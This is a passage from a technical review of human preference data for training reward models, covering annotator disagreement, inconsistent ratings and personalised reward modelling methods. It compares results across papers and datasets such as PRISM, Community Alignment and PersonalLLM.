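Annotators in Community Alignment seem to have sensibly rejected answers that brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with the question, apparently because the model had been asked for diverse values. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability on questions where it matters.

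Some preferences, notably for direct answers and structured formatting, appear in nearly every dataset. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, the equivalent of winning about one comparison in four. The regression holds length constant, so this isn't just a preference for longer answers.

Other preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raises the win rate on Chatbot Arena but lowers it more than any other quality in PRISM. Developers commonly mix such datasets to train one reward model. Suppose half the comparisons come from people who choose a refusal 35% of the time and half from people who choose it 57% of the time. The pooled figure is 46%, so the model would score refusals slightly below the alternatives, which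 describes neither group. The problem is smaller if the prompts reveal which dataset a comparison came from, because the model can then learn both sets of preferences, as Anthropic's did for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Chatbot Arena voters tend to choose against refusals, even when the request is harmful. Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers with the highest values of the refusal feature. They found that one answer typically declined a toxic request while the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

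The researchers trained a reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The model scored 8.9% on safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the other parts of the benchmark, such as mathematics and following instructions.

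So a small number of votes on one recognisable kind of request caused much of the problem, and developers could fix it without discarding the dataset. But the voters probably did prefer the answers they chose, so the researchers who reversed their votes were overruling them rather than correcting mistakes. Overruling voters is easier to defend for instructions that could hurt other people than for sexual roleplay between a consenting adult and a chatbot, which Arena voters also preferred to a refusal.

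The same votes also determine a public ranking of models. When the team recalculated it with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points.

### Paragraphs or lists

Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could test whether a feature affects everyone's choices equally. They gave each annotator $a$ a separate slope for feature $j$:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

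Here $\beta_j$ is the average slope and $\tau_j$ is how much annotators differ from one another, after allowing for the imprecision of each person's estimate.

Annotators differ by far the most over paragraphs and lists, with $\tau = 0.42$. The next largest value is 0.22, for whether a requested draft comes as prose or as an outline. Paragraphs are the least popular quality in the whole dataset, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer them to lists. If the slopes follow the bell curve in the formula, that share implies an average slope of about −0.38. One standard deviation more of the paragraph feature then multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by 0.68 for the average annotator. For someone one standard deviation more favourable to paragraphs, the multiplier is 1.04, so the format hardly matters to that person.

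The team then tested whether knowing a person's slope helps predict their choices. They fitted a common model to the half of the annotators with the fewest comparisons. For each remaining annotator, they estimated a personal slope for this one feature from up to 16 conversations, then predicted the choices in that person's other conversations. Using the personal slope raised AUC by at most 1.1%.

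The gain is statistically significant but small. Most annotators already lean the way the common model predicts, and the slope makes no difference to pairs with similar formatting. Movva and colleagues accept that methods which personalise everything at once may gain more, but they argue that changing one named feature gives developers more control. A developer can give users the paragraphs they prefer without also tailoring answers to their politics. With only a few conversations per person, it also helped to pick those in which the answers' formats differed most.

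### Error or taste

A slope summarises a person's choices over many different pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, instead examined what happens when several people judge the same pair. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of Community Alignment.) They used two datasets, based mainly on real users' requests:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
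| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose an answer or a tie, and say whether it is slightly or significantly better | Score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

A pair of answers counts as diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Before this project, both datasets were public only in aggregated form, and HelpSteer2's main release had dropped the pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers published the individual labels.

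They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, of which several can apply to one pair:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
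| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. Pooled labels tend to favour long answers, but annotators often disagree about how much detail is enough, and pooling hides this disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from mistakes, but their evidence supports this only in part. They inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. Nearly every pair differs somewhat in length, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. When three of the researchers independently labelled a further 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

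Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that datasets should preserve such variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They distinguish it from error, where a label is given for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction. They want dataset builders to release every annotator's label, as HelpSteer2 now does. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following courts, which issue one ruling and publish the dissents. They acknowledge that variation and error are hard to distinguish in practice, and a single label per person isn't enough to tell them apart.

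Annotators who find both answers acceptable still have to pick one, so some splits may reflect neither error nor strong preference. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge separately whether each answer to a prompt was acceptable. There were 107 prompts, each with three answers and three judges. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges, but picking a single winner would keep only one.

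Chua and colleagues see this as evidence that several culturally grounded answers can be valid at once. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure therefore mainly shows that people find most answers acceptable.

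### Reward models on split votes

A well-fitted reward model should score two answers far apart when annotators all prefer the same one, and close together when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

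| Training labels | No annotator opposed the majority | Annotators diverged |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 79% | 80% |
| MultiPref, all | 67% | 66% |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, all | 72% | 68% |

Majority labels remove the split before training starts, so the first and third rows aren't surprising. The other two rows, which use all the labels, are more informative. With all labels, the Bradley–Terry loss rewards a model for scoring the answers in a split pair closer together. The models' predictions became less confident on split pairs, but they also became less confident by nearly as much on pairs where people agreed. The models evidently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

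The researchers then trained a version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model on how strongly each annotator preferred an answer. The model predicts a tie if the two answers' sampled scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. Suppose A's mean score is 1 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, 31% of annotators should significantly prefer A and under 1% should significantly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, these shares are 43% and 20%. Strong preferences in opposite directions are therefore direct evidence of a wide spread, and this evidence is missing from data that records only which answer won.

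This model predicted choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model and was better at spotting controversial pairs. Given one pair on which preferences strongly diverged and one on which people agreed, it identified the controversial pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores was right 65% of the time. Ordinary reward models were right slightly less than half the time. Even the best model left most of the disagreement unpredicted, so developers who want to know where people differ still need several judgments per pair.

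Language models used as judges also usually pick a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge did so in 74% of pairs on which annotators diverged, compared with 73% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A model that refuses whenever some users think it should will therefore lose points for a policy that many people support.

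### Choices without a preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether each annotator had a preference to report, as research on taste and disagreement usually assumes. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people answered the same survey questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

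Other answers express a preference the person constructs on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Still others result from mishaps in the task, such as misunderstanding the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they expect more trouble with questions about values and harm.

In PRISM, a few participants happened to rate the same answer to the same message more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they saw no reason to feel strongly about a greeting or a correct fact, and another 14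 as constructed preferences.

The team selected these examples for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. For near-identical messages, the paper reports an inconsistency rate of 20% among 683 pairs of ratings and 55% in a check on a much larger pool. PRISM's participants also rated answers alongside others, in conversations that had gone differently, so a greeting may deserve 100 next to an error message and 50 next to a warmer greeting.

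The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests are. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to differ only in wording. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. Only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives' education, but 24% did so for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, including one person who rated them 100 and 0.

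A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One reactor request includes the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the other is about maximising power output, so some readers may have seen the first as sabotage and the second as bad engineering. Still, if this change in wording moves a judgment from one end of the scale to the other, a reward model could learn to score the wording instead of the danger.

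### What removing inconsistent annotators changed

The most widely quotable result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from that person}}.$$

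A value of 1 means that someone's ratings of privacy questions vary as much as their ratings of unrelated ones. The more consistent half of annotators, those with the lower values, rated content 13 points more harmful on average. To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. They compared the votes of groups drawn from all annotators with the votes of groups drawn only from the more consistent half.

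A serious weakness of the measure is that no one is asked the same question twice. A person who thinks one privacy question is innocent and another is dangerous gets a higher inconsistency value than someone who rates both at 90, but the first person may be paying closer attention. The "inconsistent" half may therefore have given lower harm ratings because they judge cases separately, a habit a developer would want to keep.

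The flips are also hard to interpret. In a more detailed account, the same paper reports 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Any change of voters can reverse a close majority, and removing a random half would show how many flips to expect from such a change alone. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models, but the result shows that the choice of annotators can decide many harm labels when only five people vote.

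### Fitting a reward to noise

Non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion, distort a personalised reward model more than a pooled one. If a thousand such people choose at random, their choices nearly cancel out, but one person makes too few choices for that to happen.

Suppose someone doesn't care whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists and chooses at random in 16 comparisons. There is a 21% chance that at least 11 of the choices favor the same format. A model fitted to that person alone would then learn a preference of 69% or more for that format, and give them a format they never asked for.

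The usual protection is to pull each person's estimate towards the group's, as Movva and colleagues do. If the estimate from someone's own choices is $b$ with standard error $s$, the group average is $\beta$ and people differ by a standard deviation of $\tau$, the combined estimate is approximately

$$\hat{b} = w\,b + (1-w)\,\beta, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

The person who chose paragraphs 11 times out of 16 has $b = 0.79$ on the log-odds scale and $s = 0.54$. In this example, the group average is −1, meaning that a typical person chooses paragraphs 27% of the time. If people differ a lot ($\tau = 0.7$), the model predicts that this person will choose paragraphs 53% of the time. If they hardly differ ($\tau = 0.2$), it predicts 31%, attributing most of the apparent preference to chance.

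Testing a model on choices it hasn't seen also helps separate stable preferences from noise, because noise in old choices doesn't predict new ones. Movva and colleagues found a gain of 1.1% in such a test, so at least some annotators have stable preferences about formatting, though an average gain doesn't identify which annotators do.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions separate the two sources of disagreement more directly. For a given pair, let $p_u$ be the probability that person $u$ chooses answer A, and let $\bar{p}$ and $v$ be its mean and variance across people. If people don't remember their first answer, then

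$$P(\text{two people agree}) = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2,$$
$$P(\text{one person agrees with themselves}) = \bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2v.$$

The difference is $2v$, so it measures how much preferences really vary from person to person. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each had repeated their own choices only 75% of the time, there would have been almost no individual differences to model. If they had repeated their choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would have come from stable differences between people.

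A dataset can estimate this average with only a few repeated comparisons per person. Three for each of Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators would give more than 10,000. Judging one annotator's consistency takes more, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who repeats 80% of their choices has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is enough to spot people who click at random, but not to rank the rest. Twenty repeats would also add 30% to the work of a median Community Alignment annotator, who makes 67 comparisons.

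Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest changing one thing at a time when the question comes back:

| What changes | What a different choice suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the date | The person had no settled view |
| The wording, but not the meaning | The person formed the view from the phrasing |
| The order of the two answers | The person took a shortcut, such as picking the first |
| The example, but not the value at stake | The person has no general position on that value |

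The interval between the questions matters too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people under prolonged stress may come to reward different answers, such as more emotionally reassuring ones. They have no data yet. If many annotators were under the same strain, their choices would shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels from them wouldn't average the shift out. Asking the same question again an hour later wouldn't reveal the shift either, because the annotator would still be in the same state.

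Repeating a question also won't show that annotators understand a word differently if each of them applies their own meaning consistently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both would repeat their choices perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a fault in the question that developers should fix before they personalise anything. That seems right for a common limit on harm, because everyone has to be judging the same thing. The ambiguity matters less for a reward model that serves one person, because a user who always picks the supportive answer will probably want another one next time, whatever they think "helpful" means.

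## Reward models that differ from user to user

A personalised reward model takes the user $u$ as an input along with the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so its score is $r(x, y, u)$. Developers could train a separate model for each person, but few people supply enough choices for that. Researchers therefore train most of the model on everyone's choices and let only a small part vary from user to user. That part can be a few weights, a vector computed from the user's past choices, or a written description of what the user likes.

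### Personal weights on shared scores

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that people differ mainly in how much they value the same qualities. Their model computes $B$ scores for each answer instead of one, and each user has $B$ weights for combining them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{u,k}\, R_k(x,y).$$

Suppose answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B on brevity and 1 point lower on detail. For a user who gives brevity a weight of 1.2 and detail a weight of 0.2, A's reward is higher by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this user chooses A 73% of the time. For a user with the opposite weights, A's reward is lower by 1.0, and the prediction is 27%. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of choices from each user predicts 50% for both.

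LoRe learns the scores and the weights together by minimising the usual loss over all users' choices, so nobody decides in advance what the scores measure. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1 (unlike those in the example), so the scores limit how large the differences in reward can be. These constraints also mean that LoRe can represent a user who dislikes something most people like only if one of the scores rewards its absence.

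LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling, an idea borrowed from recommender systems. A table with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 answers holds 10 million rewards. If five scores are enough to describe each answer, filling in the table takes only 5,000 weights, five per user, and 50,000 scores. Because there is no limit to the possible answers, LoRe computes the scores from the text. An existing reward model turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns how to combine them into the $B$ scores. For a new user, the scores stay fixed and only the weights need fitting.

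PAL, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, also gives each user a set of weights, but these weights describe a mixture of typical users rather than the importance of different qualities. As Bose and colleagues explain, each typical user, or prototype, is a point in the same space as the answers. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, and the reward depends on the squared distance between the answer and that point. This suits someone who wants a moderately long answer and dislikes both shorter and longer ones. A weight on a single length score can't represent that preference, because the reward would only rise or only fall as answers get longer. A second version of PAL replaces the distance with a product, which makes that version a special case of LoRe's formula.

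Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on real people's choices in two datasets. For the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, they learned the scores from 20 annotators with 150 comparisons each, then fitted weights for 20 new annotators with 50 comparisons each. LoRe predicted 66.7% of the new annotators' other choices correctly, compared with 64.3% for a pooled model. On PRISM, LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per new user but predicted 71% of choices correctly, compared with 61% for the pooled model. This ten-point gain is surprisingly large for so little information about each person, and a later attempt to reproduce it failed.

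### A vector inferred from a few choices

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder, a network that computes a vector $z$ from a few of a user's choices. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so it can adapt to a new user without any further fitting. The vector is latent, meaning that no dataset records its true value, and the encoder outputs a normal distribution over possible vectors to represent uncertainty about the user.

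The encoder $q_\psi$ and the reward model $r_\phi$ train together. For a user $u$ with a set of past choices $D_u$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c,z) - r_\phi(x,y_r,z)\big)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over users and their comparisons. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective with the user's vector added. The second is a penalty for moving away from $p(z)$, a standard distribution that is the same for everyone. Information about the user is therefore worth encoding only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The exact probability of the choices would require averaging over every possible $z$, which is intractable, so training maximises this lower bound on its logarithm instead.

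The researchers found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$. One likely reason is that when a user's choices never conflict, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so nothing in the data fixes their size. This causes trouble when one model has to learn to serve everyone, because the users with the largest rewards have the most influence on training. The team therefore replaced each reward with the average predicted chance of beating another answer $y'$:

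$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y,z) - r_\phi(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

The rescaled reward is a Borda count for a single user. It always lies between 0 and 1, which limits the weight of any one person's preferences. In simulated navigation and robotics tasks where users wanted different outcomes, the rescaled rewards produced better behaviour than the raw ones. The system also used the encoder's uncertainty to choose the questions that would reveal most about $z$, and reached the same performance after asking simulated users half as many questions.

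For language, Poddar and colleagues tested how well reward models built on GPT-2 could predict the choices of simulated users:

| Simulated users | Pooled model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two users who disagree about the middle two of four pets (contested pairs only) | 63% | 100% |
| Two users, one choosing by helpfulness and one by honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four users, each choosing by a different quality | 53% | 61% |

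The users in the last two rows choose according to GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. In the two-user case, the researchers removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so a model that doesn't distinguish between the users can do no better than 50% accuracy if each supplies half the data. The encoder only has to identify which of two known users made the choices, and a single past choice can reveal that. The method's advantage was much smaller with four users, and real populations are more varied.

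### A starting point learned for quick adaptation

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, return to personal weights but imitate the arrival of new users during training. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives every user the same starting weights $w_0$. For each user, it sets aside a tenth of the choices, $S_u$, and takes one small step that reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on them:

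$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_0; S_u).$$

It then measures how well the new weights $w_u$ predict the user's remaining choices, and adjusts both $w_0$ and the shared scores so that the same small step would have worked better. This is called meta-learning, because the training goal is to adapt well from a few examples. Taking a single step from common weights works much like pulling an individual's estimate towards the group average, since a few choices can't move the weights far.

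The method also gives more influence to users whose choices are hard to predict. It multiplies each user's loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ by $\sigma((\mathcal{L}_u - \tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the current batch and $\gamma$ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a factor of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27.

Cai and colleagues reran several earlier methods on PRISM. Their accuracies, for old and new users together, differ considerably from those in the LoRe paper:

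| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Not tested | 64.9% |

The two teams used nearly the same number of PRISM users and similar reward-model embeddings, so it is unclear why LoRe did so much worse in the second test. Each team found that its own method worked best. But the second test fits better with how little a few choices can reveal about a person, and it suggests that, on PRISM, most of these methods do no better than pooling.

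The gains from Meta Reward Modeling are also small. It beat the pooled model by half a percentage point on PRISM and by 1.2 points on Reddit summaries, with 150 comparisons per training user. The paper's headline scores are slightly higher, but they use embeddings from a newer reward model than the other methods had. Cai and colleagues also found that using more than two shared scores brought no noticeable improvement. The available preference data may therefore contain very little information about how people differ.

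Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the worst-served 10% of PRISM users, though the other methods did worse. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the model gets these users' preferences backwards, but it could also be due to chance if each user had only a few test pairs. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the worst-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

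### Preferences written out in words

SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) describes the user in words, which are easier for a person to check than weights or vectors. A language model suggests reasons for the user's past choices, writes a short persona based on those reasons, and picks the most informative examples. The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new answers, or into the input of a reward model. The method requires no demographic information or fixed list of qualities.

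Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that one persona per user is too rigid, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones at home. For each request, their model writes a new analysis that describes what three of the user's past choices suggest about the user, lists criteria with weights that add up to 100, and scores each answer by those criteria.

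In one example, a user asks for music recommendations. The analysis gives helpfulness a weight of 30, factual accuracy 20, and creativity 10. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy and nuance together get 25, and a new criterion, philosophical engagement, gets 15. A user can read such a list and correct it, but these criteria may not have been the real reasons for the past choices.

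Safety has a weight of 5 in both lists, in the second case because the user's past choices showed no particular concern about it. An unsafe answer could therefore still score well if it was helpful and well written. A developer who tuned a language model on these scores would need a separate limit on harm, like the one in Safe RLHF.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates analyses written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for picking the answer the user chose and, with half the weight, for criteria that match the user's stated preferences. The last stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

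In the P-GenRM team's tests on users of Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe raised a trained reward model's accuracy from 67% to 70%, and P-GenRM reached 73%. On PRISM, SynthesizeMe did not improve on the pooled model's 63%, while P-GenRM reached 65%. P-GenRM gained about three more points by generating 16 analyses for the user, adding eight based on the choices of similar users, and combining the scores.

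These gains may not come entirely from personalisation, because a model that reasons about the answers before scoring them may simply be a better judge. One test partly separates the two effects. When P-GenRM used only the choices of similar users, its accuracy fell from 73% to 67% on Chatbot Arena and from 65% to 58% on PRISM, which suggests that the user's own choices matter.

Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 60% with one past choice per user, 65% with two, and 73% with either three or four. Zhang and colleagues argue that three is the smallest number that can show a consistent pattern. But three choices are too few to measure someone's tastes precisely, and accuracy didn't improve with a fourth, which suggests that the model is mostly recognising broad types of users. The test included only 131 people, so the jump between two and three choices may be partly due to chance.

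The researchers also used P-GenRM to tune an 8-billion-parameter language model. Three AI judges that saw the users' past preferences rated its answers 3.35 out of 5 on average for personalisation, compared with 2.95 before tuning and 3.16 for an untuned 70-billion-parameter model. The users didn't rate these answers.

### Simulated users made from reward models

Researchers often simulate users because data from real people is expensive to collect or too limited. Most participants in the PRISM dataset made too few choices for researchers to train and test a separate reward model for each person. Existing datasets also can't show what a participant would think of a new answer. A program, by contrast, can produce 100,000 choices for a simulated user and judge any new text in the same way.

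PersonalLLM, a dataset by Zollo and colleagues (2024), is a common source of such users. It has about 10,400 prompts, each with eight answers from leading language models, and ten reward models have scored every answer. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model:

$$s_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\, R_k(x,y).$$

For each prompt, Bose and colleagues paired the answer with the highest combined score with the one with the lowest, and recorded the first as the user's choice. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The sum of the squared weights is 0.1 if all ten are equal and 1 if a single reward model has all the weight. On average it is

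$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+10\alpha},$$

which gives 0.99 for $\alpha = 0.001$ and 0.55 for $\alpha = 0.1$. With the lower value, nearly every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models. Even with the higher value, which the researchers call "near uniform", users are far from weighting the reward models equally.

LoRe predicted about 94% of the choices of the most varied users, compared with 86% for the pooled model. But PersonalLLM simulates each user with a formula of the same form as LoRe's, a weighted sum of shared scores with weights that add up to 1. LoRe's main assumption is therefore true of these users by construction, and it may not hold for real people.

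The simulated users are also easier to predict than people. They never contradict themselves, and they compare the best of eight answers with the worst, which avoids close decisions. The differences between simulated users come from how developers built ten reward models, most of which were meant to capture preferences that people share. The preferences of someone who wants a faith-based or blunt answer may not resemble any mixture of the ten.

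These tests are still useful for finding faults. If a method can't recover preferences that are consistent and fit its assumptions, it is unlikely to do better with real ones.

### How much personalisation gains, and what it costs

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, using reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first dataset, from Reddit, contains the choices of the five most active annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project. The second is their version of PersonalLLM, in which eight reward models each simulate one user. The third dataset, P-SOUPS, has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, level of information and style.

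The table compares a pooled model, a separate model for each user, and a shared model that learns a vector (a user embedding) for each user. The last design comes from Li and colleagues (2024), whose P-DPO method applies the same idea directly to a language model.

| Dataset | Comparisons per user | Pooled | Separate models | User embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
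| Reddit summaries | 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 100,000 | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 50% | 74% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS | 50,000 | 49% | 80% | 86% |

Personalized reward models improve most on a pooled model where users disagree most. Every pair in P-SOUPS divides the simulated users, so the pooled model does no better than chance. Of the users studied, only the Reddit annotators are real people, and for them separate models did worse than the pooled model even with 35,000 comparisons each. The model with a user embedding did four points better than the pooled model with that much data, but two points worse with 1,000 comparisons per person, which is already far more than most users would provide.

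The Reddit data understates what personalisation could achieve, because OpenAI trained these annotators to agree with its researchers. Each annotator sided with the majority in 81 to 87% of cases. Dong and colleagues point out that personalisation can improve on a pooled model's accuracy only up to the rate at which individuals repeat their own choices. Simulated users always repeat theirs, but nobody knows how often the Reddit annotators would.

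New users need a different approach, because 30 comparisons are too few to train a full model. In PersonalLLM, training the pooled model further on a new user's 30 comparisons lowered its accuracy from 74% to 71%. Group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a network to predict choices from a few examples of earlier ones, reached 83% with the same data. A separate model trained on the user's full data reached 85%. This shows that a model can adapt quickly to a new user who resembles the earlier ones and always chooses consistently.

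Variational preference learning did no better than the pooled model on PersonalLLM. Its accuracy was the same for each of the eight users, which suggests that the reward model had stopped using the vector $z$. The training objective allows this because an encoder that gives every user the standard distribution incurs no penalty.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalisation tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability. They started with a reward model that already did well on both, then trained it further on each dataset. These are its accuracies on the safety and reasoning parts of the benchmark RewardBench:

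| Further training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit, pooled | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit, separate models | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% |

Separate models lost up to ten points on safety, but pooled models trained on the same datasets lost more in every case. So the loss seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory data, not from fitting the model to one person. Developers should still test for it, because any system that keeps learning from its users' choices goes through this kind of training.

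### Users with rare preferences

Average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. One of the eight users in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices correctly, the model with a user embedding 57%, and a separate model for this user 71%. Learning from other people improved average accuracy, but it pulled the predictions for this user towards preferences the user didn't have.

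Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, studied this problem with larger simulated populations. For one, they created 100 users from PersonalLLM's reward models, measured how often the other users agreed with each user's choices, and called the 15% with the least agreement the minority. The other population had 500 users, of whom 60% preferred an academic style, 25% a business style, and 5% each an entertaining, a literary and a plain style.

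| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | Styles minority | Styles majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| User embedding | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

Two of the personalised methods did worse than pooling for the PersonalLLM minority. The training loss adds up errors over all comparisons, so a method can lower it most by improving predictions for common preferences, even if it can also represent rare ones.

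PAFO aims to help the minority without making anyone else worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. It first trains a model on everyone, which mostly learns the majority's preferences, and then trains a copy further on the minority's choices. On the style data, this specialist predicted 83% of the minority's choices but only 49% of the majority's. The method therefore combines the two models in a single one, which learns from the specialist on minority users' pairs and from the general model on the rest:

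$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PAFO}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}.$$

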